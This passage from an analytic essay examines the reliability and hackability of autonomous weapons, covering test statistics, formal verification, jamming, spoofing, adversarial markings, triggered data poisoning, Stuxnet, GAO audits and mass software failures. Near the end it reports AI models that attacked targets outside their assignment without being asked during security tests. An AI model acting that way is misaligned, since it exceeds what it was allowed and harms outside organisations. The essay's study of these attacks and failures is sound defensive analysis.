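Simulation can supply the number of trials needed. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their requirement would fall from 1.14 million years to about 16 months. A weapon that seldom has to decide on an attack might also be tested quickly this way, but the people who write the simulation have to guess how the enemy, the civilians and the weather will behave. A weapon can pass every test in a simulation that leaves out the situation in which it will fail.

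### What a mathematical proof can add

In formal verification, engineers write the specification as mathematical statements and prove that the code satisfies them for every possible input, so they don't need to sample. For the Therac-25, one such statement might have been that the strong beam never comes on unless the turntable is in the X-ray position. A sound proof that accounted for timing would have covered every typing speed, including the one that AECL's testers never tried.

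In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini saw two weaknesses in using proofs to show that software is reliable. A proof can contain mistakes, though they expected better techniques to reduce this problem greatly. More fundamentally, a proof relies on a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. They thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but knew of no case where they yet did. Engineers have since verified more ambitious programs, including parts of the software for an uncrewed helicopter, but the descriptions can still be wrong. Even if engineers had proved that the 737 MAX's MCAS program met its specification, it would still have brought down two aircraft, because the specification itself was wrong.

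The specification for a learned target classifier is hard even to write, because it would have to define, in terms of pixels, what distinguishes a combatant from a farmer with a shovel. If anyone could write that definition, the developers could have programmed it directly instead of training the system on examples. They can prove narrower properties, such as that slightly brightening a particular picture will not change the answer, but that doesn't show that the answer was right.

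Proof is more useful for the simple controls around the classifier. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues list geographic limits, time limits and remote deactivation among the measures that can reduce risk. Engineers could plausibly prove that the weapon's code never permits firing outside specified coordinates or after a specified time.

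Such a combination can also make high reliability easier to demonstrate. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a design whose reliability can be assessed with simple arithmetic. A complicated channel does the whole job, while a much simpler one handles only what is critical. Suppose the complicated channel fails once in 10,000 uses, and assessors estimate a 1 in 100 chance that the simple one contains any fault. If those two estimates are independent, the chance that both channels fail on a given use is at most one in a million. This design works well for shutting down a reactor, because a simple device can detect when the core is too hot. In a weapon, a simple check on coordinates can prevent an attack on the wrong town, but it can't identify the people in the intended target area.

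### Reliable for what, where and in whose hands?

Nathan Wood (2024) argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that a weapon's reliability should be judged for a particular task, environment and user, rather than treated as a property of the machine, as it has been in the discussion so far. On this view, no general verdict on autonomous weapons is possible.

His first example is how often a rifle jams. It may hardly ever jam in a laboratory, jam more often in a forest and more often still in a sandy desert. The user matters too, since a trained marine who keeps sand out of the breech may get better results in the desert than a novice would elsewhere. A single reliability score for the rifle would not show these differences.

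His other main example is the anti-radiation missile. Such a missile generally locks on to the strongest radio source in its field of view and destroys it, and it cannot tell a military radar from a civilian one. If a commander fires it into an area that contains both, it may well hit the civilian radar. Wood does not count this as a malfunction, because the missile did what anyone who understood it would have predicted. In his view, the commander was negligent to use it there.

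Wood also thinks it might be acceptable for a fully autonomous system to clear an enemy trench without human supervision, if the area is small, the period is short and everything present is military. He argues that armies already shell trenches without making a fresh judgement for each round.

This is a good argument against "never", at least when the only reason for "never" is that machines fail. A high error rate in telling soldiers from civilians matters little where there are no civilians. The trench is a slightly harder case than Wood suggests, because it may hold wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the law protects. His comparison is fair if the alternative is shelling, which cannot spare them either, but less fair if the alternative is infantry who could see a raised hand.

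The argument is much less helpful to anyone who wants to deploy a weapon now. If reliability depends on task, environment and user, so does the evidence for it. A weapon meant for ten different environments may need 30,000 trials without a failure in each. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticisms of one military AI system do not always apply to others. The same must be true of favourable evidence. A good record in trenches would not show that a weapon was safe in a city.

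Wood's examples also favour his conclusion, because the missile follows a rule that fits in one sentence, so its user can work out where the rule will cause trouble. Even an expert user may not know where a learned classifier will fail. Wood replies that a system can be opaque and still reliable, as combat dogs are. That is true, but handlers trust a dog after long experience of how it behaves, and no one has that experience with a new weapon.

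Another reason to be wary of leaving so much to competent users is that a commander under pressure may well fire the missile into the mixed area. Boeing relied on pilots reacting as it expected, and the Army assumed that nobody ran a Patriot for very long. Anyone writing rules for a weapon has to consider how soldiers will use it, and might reasonably prefer a broad prohibition to a list of permitted uses that nobody can enforce. This argument is about enforcement, though, so it needs evidence about how armies behave.

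Some existing proposals allow for much of Wood's point. The Red Cross committee's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, as Blanchard and colleagues quote it, covers those "designed or used" in such a way that people cannot sufficiently understand and predict their effects. The word "used" makes the test depend on the circumstances. Blanchard and colleagues add that predictability is a matter of degree, and that even a highly unpredictable weapon might be acceptable under certain conditions if it could do almost no harm. Somebody still has to decide how much risk is tolerable, because testing cannot settle that question.

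### How consistent are frontier AI systems?

The claim that machines are not yet reliable enough is easier to test than the claim that they never will be, because it is about present machines. Some of the best-known measurements come from METR, which compares AI models with skilled people on software tasks. It measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person, then estimates the lengths at which a model has a 50 per cent and an 80 per cent chance of success.

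The gap between the 50 per cent and 80 per cent figures can be very large. When METR first measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it put the 50 per cent figure at about 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80 per cent figure at 27 minutes. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the 50 per cent figure to 5 hours 20 minutes. By May 2026, METR was reporting a 50 per cent figure of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, near the limit of what its tasks can measure. These 50 per cent figures are rising fast, but they are for tasks on which the model fails as often as it succeeds. Even a model with an 80 per cent chance of completing each task has only about an 11 per cent chance of completing ten independent tasks in a row.

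METR's figures do not separately measure how consistently a model performs the same task, because a model could score 50 per cent by always solving half the tasks and never solving the rest. Repeated runs of the same task would give more direct evidence, but a few runs are not enough. If a model did something dangerous in 6 per cent of its runs, a tester who ran it ten times would have about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong.

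METR's results support Amodei's view that frontier systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, if the weapon would depend on a general-purpose model to carry out a long task by itself. A failure rate of 1 in 5 would have to fall by a factor of 2,000 to reach 1 in 10,000. Longer time horizons don't show that failure rates are falling that much, because a model can become able to finish longer tasks half the time without becoming nearly perfect at short ones.

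Results from software work are much weaker evidence about a narrow classifier that recognises one type of radar or armoured vehicle because, according to Wood, a result for one task does not carry over to the other. People who say such a classifier should not be deployed yet need trials of that classifier in the places where an army intends to use it, and the need is even greater for people who want to deploy it.

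## Hacking, malware and deception by an enemy

Even good trials in the right places measure only how often a classifier fails by chance. They show much less about how often it will fail once an enemy has studied it.

If a weapon's software fails on one input in a million, its owners may never see it fail, but an enemy who captures a copy can test inputs on it in a laboratory without risk. A few million random tries would probably turn up one that makes it fail, and a well-designed search would need far fewer. If the enemy can then present the same input in battle, the weapon will nearly always fail there. A low measured failure rate therefore protects an army only if the failing inputs are hard to find.

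According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), an audit of American weapons, an attacker with full access to a system may also wait for a good moment to use that access, so years of faultless exercises do not rule out a compromise.

### How an enemy can attack a weapon

An intruder who gains access to a computer can read its data, change them or give it commands. Scharre cites two hackers who revealed in 2015 that they could remotely control the transmission, steering and brakes of certain cars on the road. Malware can do similar damage without a person directing it. It can also travel on a portable drive, so it can infect a weapon that is not connected to the internet.

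An attacker can jam or spoof a machine's radio signals without breaking into its computer. A jammer fills a frequency with noise until the receiver can't pick out the real signal. A spoofer sends a false signal that the receiver accepts, such as a satellite-navigation signal that makes a drone miscalculate its position. Encryption protects well against forged commands, because the forger lacks the key, but it doesn't stop jamming. Engineers can make jamming harder by using directional antennas or hopping between frequencies, though a strong jammer close to the receiver will usually still block the signal.

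An enemy can also deceive systems that recognise targets. *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (Eckersley, 2018) describes markings that make a classifier mistake a harmless object for a threat, or a threat for something harmless. In one demonstration, researchers made a model turtle that classifiers identified as a rifle. People often can't see anything odd about such markings, and an attacker can work them out without looking inside the classifier. In Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, the philosopher David Danks says a few pieces of tape can make a self-driving car read a stop sign as a speed limit. He calls this "passive hacking" because the attacker changes only the machine's surroundings.

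Camouflage and decoys have always fooled soldiers too, but a pattern that would not fool a person can fool a classifier, which may still report high confidence. Scharre cites a study that used images that look to people like static or wavy lines. Neural networks identified them as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Requiring high confidence before a weapon fires would not have caught these errors. Eckersley wrote eight years ago that defences had made such attacks harder but had not prevented them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) still lists attacks that exploit the weaknesses of AI systems among the main ways to misuse AI.

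An enemy can also corrupt the data a system learns from. Eckersley describes planted examples that make a system much less accurate. Developers would probably notice that in testing, but they might miss a subtler attack, in which the system behaves normally except when it sees a mark the attacker chose.

Finally, an enemy can exploit predictable behaviour, which Scharre calls "behavioral hacking". If a weapon always spares vehicles with a red cross, an enemy can paint one on an ammunition truck. The trick would also work on a soldier, at least until he found out what the truck carried, but the weapon will keep sparing such trucks until someone changes its software.

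### What attackers have done

The best-documented case of malware destroying machinery is Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010. It reached the control computers at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant even though they were not connected to the internet. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich the uranium, until some broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged a role.

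Stuxnet proves that malware can get into an isolated system and do physical damage, but also that such an attack can take a lot of work. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of the plant. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers, but the program was built to do damage only where it found a particular arrangement of equipment. The malware also had plenty of time to work, because the centrifuges ran for months on end. An attacker would have almost no time to interfere with a missile that flies for four minutes, and so would have to get in before launch.

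Insurgents in Iraq watched live video from American Predator drones using a program that cost $26. The drones were sending some of their video unencrypted, and the program picked it up. Officials told the Los Angeles Times (2009) that the insurgents had not broken into any military communications system. The Daily Beast (2009) reported that the US government had known of the weakness since the 1990s but had assumed that local adversaries would not know how to exploit it.

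There was no evidence that the insurgents could steer the drones or disrupt their flights, so the case doesn't show that they could have turned one against its owners. But someone who can see a drone's video may realise that he is being watched and leave. The government's mistaken assumption about the enemy in Iraq also resembles those behind the Dhahran and 737 MAX disasters, although at Dhahran officials misjudged their own soldiers.

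In October 2011, Wired reported that malware had infected computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews remotely fly armed Predator and Reaper drones over other countries. Its sources described a program that recorded keystrokes and kept returning after technicians removed it. The Air Force called the malware a nuisance and replied that it was a common type that steals login details, that it had arrived on portable drives, and that the infected equipment was separate from the flight controls. Crews kept flying, according to both accounts. Ordinary malware that may not have been aimed at the base had reached computers there, but nothing made public suggests that anyone could have used it to steer an aircraft.

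In December 2011, Iran displayed an RQ-170, a secret American surveillance drone, apparently almost intact. An unnamed Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed the drone's control link and then fed it false navigation signals, so that it landed in Iran as if it were returning to its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the engineer's account remains unconfirmed. Researchers from the University of Texas showed in 2012 that false GPS signals could lead a small civilian drone astray, but military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to imitate.

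None of these cases involved an autonomous weapon, and all except Stuxnet involved remotely controlled aircraft. There is no publicly confirmed case of an enemy taking over an armed drone and firing its weapons. Armed forces have good reasons to keep such an event secret, so the lack of confirmed cases is only modestly reassuring.

### What American testers found

Tests by friendly hackers provide better evidence of how easily an enemy could get in. Between 2012 and 2017, according to GAO, Pentagon testers found "mission-critical" vulnerabilities in nearly all the major weapon systems under development that they tested. In one case, two testers gained access to a weapon system in an hour and full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could see what the operators saw. One team made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters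 to continue. An enemy with such access might use it to mislead a human approver.

Most of the weaknesses that GAO describes were ordinary. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and several found commercial software still using its default passwords. One programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and its officials blamed a contractor's error.

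The operators often failed to notice the attacks. One team worked inside a system undetected for several weeks. When another team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing, because unexplained crashes were normal. Frequent malfunctions therefore also make attacks harder to notice. In another case, the intrusion-detection software worked correctly, but its warning was always red and the operators had stopped paying attention to it.

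These tests probably missed many flaws. Most lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours, while a determined enemy could spend months or years. The testers also looked for the easiest way in rather than every possible one. However, GAO cautions that a programme may correct flaws before a weapon enters service, and that its examples do not apply to every weapon. Programme officials dismissed some of the tests as unrealistic. At least one system kept out remote attackers, though not people with physical access.

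Known flaws can take a long time to fix. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security updates within 21 days of their release, but that fully testing an update could take months. Some weapons must also return to particular places to receive updates. Careful testing is justified because an update that disrupts a missile, unlike one that disrupts an email system, could be catastrophic, but it also gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw.

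GAO's later reports are mixed. Its 2020 review called the programmes' cybersecurity efforts "inconsistent", as Doubleday (2020) reported for Inside Cybersecurity. Defense Daily's *Cyber Security Requirements In Weapon System Contracts A Work In Progress* described a further audit, which found progress but also contracts with unclear cybersecurity requirements or none. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), fewer major programmes carried out cybersecurity assessments before key events than a year earlier. Among programmes meant to deliver quickly, only 4 of 19 had completed the assessments on time or planned to, compared with 3 of 12 the year before. These figures cover the timing of assessments and don't measure whether the weapons have become easier to break into.

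The Pentagon may also be less able to find out, because in 2025 it made large staff cuts in the office that oversees weapons testing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* mentions gaps in their knowledge of electronic warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing. GAO identified a risk, but no known case of a defective weapon reaching the troops.

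### The radio link

The systems in GAO's examples had human operators, and the testers still got in. This is a serious problem for the use of hacking as an argument for human control. Someone who controls a drone from a distance relies on computers and a radio link that carries video one way and commands the other. An enemy can jam the link, try to forge its signals or, if it is unencrypted, watch the video. The ground station adds more computers to infect and people to trick into helping.

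GAO reports that the Pentagon's testing office regards any exchange of information as a potential way in for an adversary. A remotely piloted drone must exchange information for as long as its pilot controls it. A weapon that receives no messages after launch has no communications link to attack in flight. So if the fear of hacking is a good reason to distrust a weapon, it may be a reason to prefer one that selects its own targets and needs no link.

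The Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to Russian electronic warfare. Developers responded with software that steers the drone in the last stretch of its flight. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the drone keeps following it even if it loses its link to the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that this kind of automation had raised the success rate of attacks from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Such wartime figures are hard to check, but even half that improvement would give an army a strong reason to use the software.

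A drone of this kind is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, because a person has chosen the target. However, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct human control. It also reported that British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One of them told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop."

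The objection is right that the radio link is a weakness, and that people who cite hacking in favour of human control usually overlook it. But a weapon without a link isn't necessarily safer, because the two designs tend to fail in different ways. A remotely piloted drone that an enemy jams usually circles, flies home or crashes without attacking, whereas an autonomous weapon that an enemy deceives may attack the wrong people. Anyone worried mainly about mistaken killings should therefore prefer the remotely piloted drone. A commander whose soldiers were counting on the strike might not, since some of them may die without it.

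A weapon without a control link still takes in information, and many weapons rely on satellites to determine their position. According to press reports in late 2024, Ukrainian forces used false navigation signals to send Russian Shahed drones off course, and some ended up in Belarus. A Shahed normally flies to coordinates that a person set before launch, so these drones went astray without anyone breaking into a control link. An autonomous weapon also relies on sensors, which an enemy can deceive, and on preloaded software, which can carry malware like that which damaged the centrifuges at Natanz.

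Danks warns in Increment that if a weapon has an off button, the enemy will try very hard to press it. He would rather have a person decide whether the weapon should start its mission, and accept that nobody may be able to recall it afterwards. Eckersley is more worried about losing the means to intervene. He argues that when people are far away or have little say, they may take longer to realise that an enemy controls the system, and they can't walk over and switch it off. Both are right, because the owner needs the same link to call off an attack that an enemy can use to interfere.

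Radio jamming does not force an army to choose autonomy at short range, because a pilot can control a drone by cable instead. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, which jamming cannot affect. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so it wouldn't suit an aircraft that has to cross a country.

| Weak point | Remotely piloted drone | Autonomous weapon with no link after launch |
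|---|---|---|
| Radio link | Jamming cuts off the operator; an intruder may watch or, if security fails, give orders | Nothing to jam, but the owner cannot recall the weapon |
| Navigation | False signals can lead it astray, though the operator may notice | False signals can lead it astray with nobody watching |
| Target recognition | A decoy has to fool a person | A decoy has to fool only the software |
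| Malware | Can enter through the aircraft or the ground station | Can enter before launch |
| Predictable behaviour | Operators can change tactics after one trick | The same trick works until someone changes the software |

Many weapons combine the two designs. A Ukrainian drone that can follow a marked target by itself needs a radio link for most of its flight and image recognition at the end, so an enemy can attack either. Which design is safer under attack depends on whether the enemy is better at jamming or at deception, and on whether it is worse to miss a target or to hit the wrong one.

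### A helicopter that resisted its attackers

Break-ins are more preventable than GAO's findings might suggest. In 2012, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, which used formal verification to protect vehicles from hackers. One of these vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers rebuilt its mission computer around seL4, a kernel (the core program that controls what all other programs may do) whose code had been mathematically proved to match its specification. They used the kernel to keep less trustworthy software, such as the camera's, away from the functions the helicopter needed to fly.

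DARPA then had professional hackers attack it. They were given control of the camera software, which a real enemy would first have to gain, but could not break into the rest of the system. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), by Gerwin Klein, June Andronick and colleagues, describes a later test in February 2017, when the helicopter flew a mission in Arizona while rogue camera software and malware from a USB stick attacked its computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight, and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

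Klein and several of his co-authors helped create seL4, so they had an interest in its success. The failed attacks lasted only a few weeks and, like GAO's short tests, prove little about what an enemy with years to work could do. The proof is stronger evidence than the attacks, within the usual limits of formal verification, because it covers every input, not only those the hackers tried.

The kernel is also tiny, with roughly 10,000 lines of code, while Scharre puts the F-35 fighter at more than 20 million. He cites studies that found 15 to 50 errors in every 1,000 lines of ordinary commercial software, and between 0.1 and 0.5 after rigorous testing. Even at the lowest of these rates, 20 million lines would contain about 2,000 errors. Many would be harmless, but an attacker needs only a few harmful ones. The Little Bird's engineers arranged the system so that an error in the camera software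 could not bring down the helicopter, rather than trying to prove everything correct.

This protection works equally well whether a person or a program chooses the targets. It does not stop an enemy from jamming the radio, imitating a satellite's signal or painting a misleading pattern on a truck.

### Faster attackers and faster defenders

The hackers who attacked the Little Bird were people, but by 2026 AI systems could do a growing share of such work. That September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The company's 2025 safety framework reserved that level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had first treated a model as "High", the level below, about seven months earlier. These classifications are the company's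 own, and the public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests.

The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested an early version of the AI model Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a simulated supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment without being asked. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent. A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software the victim gets from someone else, and GAO noted in 2018 that many weapons rely on commercial and open-source software.

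Some attacks have also reached real organisations, including Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three others during tests that the company had set up incorrectly. None of these attacks was on a weapon, and a military network may be much harder to enter. But GAO's testers got into weapons by using basic tools and guessing passwords, so an attacker might not need the most capable AI.

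Eckersley argued in 2018 that AI should be kept out of weapons, partly because attackers had a significant advantage over defenders. AI has since strengthened both sides. In the final of a DARPA contest in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. A weapon's owner can run the same kind of search, with full access to the code, and correct the flaws it finds before the weapon enters service. AI may also make formal proofs easier to produce. If a property has been correctly proved, no input can break it, so even a faster attacker has to look for a way around the proof.

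Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more probably depends on how quickly defenders can install fixes. If AI cuts the time needed to find a flaw from months to days, but an army still needs months to test each update, attackers gain even when both sides have the same tools. Older weapons are likely to be the most vulnerable, because their designers gave little thought to hackers and their owners update them slowly. A new drone with a small, verified software core and frequent updates could become harder to hack than anything now in service.

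Better software will not end jamming, because jamming does not depend on flaws in the code. No matter who gains from AI, an army still has to decide in advance what its drones should do when they lose contact with their operators.

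## When many machines fail together

An army will probably give all its drones the same instructions for what to do when they lose contact. If the instructions are wrong, every drone will make the same mistake, whereas soldiers who misunderstand an order tend to misunderstand it in different ways. This is the main reason to think that machine failures can be larger than human ones.

### Shared causes and fast chains

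In a common-mode failure, a single cause defeats several supposedly separate systems. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had power from the grid, 13 backup generators, and 30-foot seawalls. As Scharre recounts, the 2011 earthquake cut off the grid and also raised a tsunami more than 40 feet high, which flooded 12 of the generators. The operators could no longer pump enough water to cool the reactors, which melted down. Multiplying the chance of losing the grid by the chance of losing each generator would have understated the risk, because the losses were not independent.

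Machines that run identical software can all fail at once because they share the same flaws. Scharre mentions eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. All eight ran the same program and met the same condition, so they failed together without the fault spreading from one aircraft to another. Eight human pilots would be very unlikely to all lose the ability to fly at the same place.

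Failures can also spread from one part of a system to another. The sociologist Charles Perrow calls two parts tightly coupled when there is "no slack or buffer or give" between them. In a tightly coupled system, one failure triggers the next before anyone can act. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), applies Perrow's definition to weapons.

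Perrow's best-known example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, so their water could not get through, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. Pressure rose until a relief valve opened. The valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and twenty minutes.

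Perrow concluded that accidents are "normal", meaning inevitable rather than frequent, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Designers cannot foresee every combination of small faults, so one they missed will eventually occur. Complexity then hides what has gone wrong, and tight coupling leaves no time to find out. UNIDIR expects at least some autonomous weapons to be both complex and tightly coupled.

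A rival school, high-reliability theory, points to organisations that run dangerous systems with few accidents, such as aircraft-carrier crews and air traffic control centres. These organisations put safety first, rehearse constantly, install backups and learn from small errors. Perrow's side replies that safety always competes with other goals, and that backups can cause accidents by making a system harder to understand and tempting people to take risks.

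The US Navy's submarines are good evidence for the high-reliability view. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 of them outside combat, about one every three years. After losing the last of these, the USS Thresher, it began a programme called SUBSAFE, which strictly controls how submarines are designed, built and tested. In 2003, a rear admiral told Congress that the Navy had lost only one submarine since the programme began, the Scorpion in 1968, which the programme had not certified.

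The two views are easier to reconcile than their supporters suggest, because an accident can be inevitable in the long run and still be very rare. To someone deciding whether to board a submarine, the accident rate matters more than whether an accident will eventually happen. But Scharre doubts that armed forces in many countries could apply SUBSAFE's standards to autonomous weapons, and notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents than American ones. The U.S. Navy also has only a few dozen submarines and keeps each for decades, while armies may buy thousands of drones and lose them within weeks.

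### How much damage before someone stops it

Scharre proposes measuring a system's "damage potential", the harm it could do if it failed before a person corrected it. This depends on how hazardous the task is and how long the failure takes to correct. For a weapon, it also depends on how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. Because a software flaw in one weapon is likely to exist in every copy, he adds up the damage potential of all copies in operation at once.

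Suppose Scharre's imaginary radar-hunting drone carries eight missiles, can fire one a minute, and has software that begins to mistake friendly radars for enemy ones. Suppose also that a controller who must approve each strike wrongly approves one before seeing the mistake, while a controller who can only interrupt the drone needs just under three minutes to understand what is happening and stop it.

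| The human's role | What ends the attack | Wrong strikes by one drone | Wrong strikes by 50 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The controller refuses the second strike | 1 | Up to 50 |
| On the loop | The controller interrupts | 3 | Up to 150 |
| Out of the loop | The drone runs out of missiles | 8 | Up to 400 |

The software is equally faulty in all three cases. If the first controller to notice could warn the others, the fleet's totals would be lower when people are in or on the loop. But if a controller in the loop approved whatever the drone proposed, the result would be the same as with no controller. UNIDIR also points out that a commander may prefer radio silence to surprise the enemy, in which case nobody could interrupt the drone.

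By Scharre's measure, an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control and still be more dangerous. The measure doesn't determine which an army should choose, because a smaller chance of a larger disaster may be better or worse overall.

### The lower average or the smaller disaster?

Suppose a thousand soldiers each decide once whether to attack, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of getting it wrong. They will make 20 errors on average, and more than 35 in fewer than one in a thousand such operations.

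Now replace them with a thousand identical machines that have a 1 per cent chance of all failing at once and otherwise make no mistakes. They average only 10 errors per operation, half the human figure, but that average comes from making no errors in 99 operations out of 100 and 1,000 errors in the other.

The argument for choosing the machines is that a person killed by mistake loses just as much whether he dies alone or with 999 others. Over a hundred operations, the soldiers would make about 2,000 errors and the machines, on average, about 1,000. An army that kept the soldiers because it feared one terrible day would be accepting about 1,000 more mistakes. Those scattered mistakes would attract less attention, but that is a poor reason to prefer them.

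The argument for choosing the soldiers is that harm can grow faster than the number of errors. An army can survive 20 mistaken attacks, investigate them and apologise, but a thousand in an hour might destroy much of its own force or start a war. With these numbers, the machines do more harm on average if doubling the number of errors multiplies the harm by more than about 2.3, so the effect doesn't have to be strong.

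A clean record is also weak evidence that the machines are safe. An army with these machines would have a 37 per cent chance of completing a hundred operations without a single error, and might well conclude that they never fail. A larger fleet would not provide more evidence, because a thousand copies of one program meeting the same conditions amount to one trial. By the rule of three, the army would need about 150 varied operations without a fleet-wide failure to show that the chance of one is below 2 per cent, the point at which the machines' average would equal the soldiers'.

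The average should probably be the deciding factor when each error does separate harm, as with most road accidents. The extreme should count for more when many errors together could cause something irreversible, as they could with armed drones patrolling a border between two nuclear powers during a crisis. The example also assumes that all the machines act before anyone can intervene. If someone could stop the machines after 30 errors, they would have the lower average without a much worse extreme, so the comparison depends heavily on how fast people can stop a failing system.

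### Three civilian failures

On 6 May 2010, with markets already nervous about bad economic news from Europe, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth more than $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program placed orders at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. When high-speed trading programs began passing the contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster. The Dow Jones index of large American companies lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes. In his statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), then a commissioner of the American futures regulator, says the markets "went into shock" and the disruption spread to other venues within minutes.

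In this account, each program followed its instructions, and the harm came from how the programs reacted to one another. The account is disputed, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. But according to Scharre, the various analyses agree that automated trading at least made the crash worse. The fall in the futures market ended after an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, and share prices recovered most of their losses that afternoon. People would have been too slow to order that pause, so fast automated systems may need simple automatic safeguards.

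Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had no such safeguard on the program that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, describes how the firm set out to install new code on eight servers in the summer of 2012, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function, unused since 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. In 2005, programmers had moved the code that told the old function when an order was complete, and nobody had retested the function.

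When trading opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. The system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight Capital lost over $460 million. The losses brought the firm close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Knight had people on the loop throughout. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account but could not quickly tell where it came from. Technicians then tried to correct the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those too and turned a fault on one machine into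 a common-mode failure.

The largest of the three failures began on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent an update file to Windows computers running its security software. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file required the software to check a 21st piece of information when the program supplied only 20. The software tried to read past the end of the list, and the computer crashed. The mismatch had existed since February, but in every test and every earlier file the 21st entry had been a wildcard, which accepts anything, so the software had never had to check it. The program that checked new files was also written as if there would be 21 pieces of information, so it did not catch the error.

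More than 8 million computers went into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could not stay on long enough to receive the correction, so someone had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that about 99 per cent of its Windows systems were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

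None of these systems was a weapon, and in all three cases some of the damage could be repaired. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of the flash crash, and owners restarted their computers. An army can't undo a missile strike, so operators would have to stop faulty weapons before the first wrong shots, and they may have much less than 45 minutes to do it.

### Do the remedies work?

One remedy is to give the machines different software. If ten programs each controlled 100 of the thousand machines, and each program had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, there would still be an average of 10 errors per operation. The chance of all thousand failing together would almost disappear, but at least 100 machines would fail in nearly one operation in ten.

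However, separately written programs do not fail independently. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence problem, all from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test inputs. Six versions never failed, and the rest got more than 99 per cent of the inputs right. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently. On a few inputs, eight failed together.

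The students made some of the same mistakes because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Using different versions still helps, since most failures in the experiment affected only one version at a time. Learned systems may share more mistakes because developers often train them on similar data, and a picture altered to fool one classifier often fools others. Using different software would also do little to prevent a flash crash, because the programs involved are already different.

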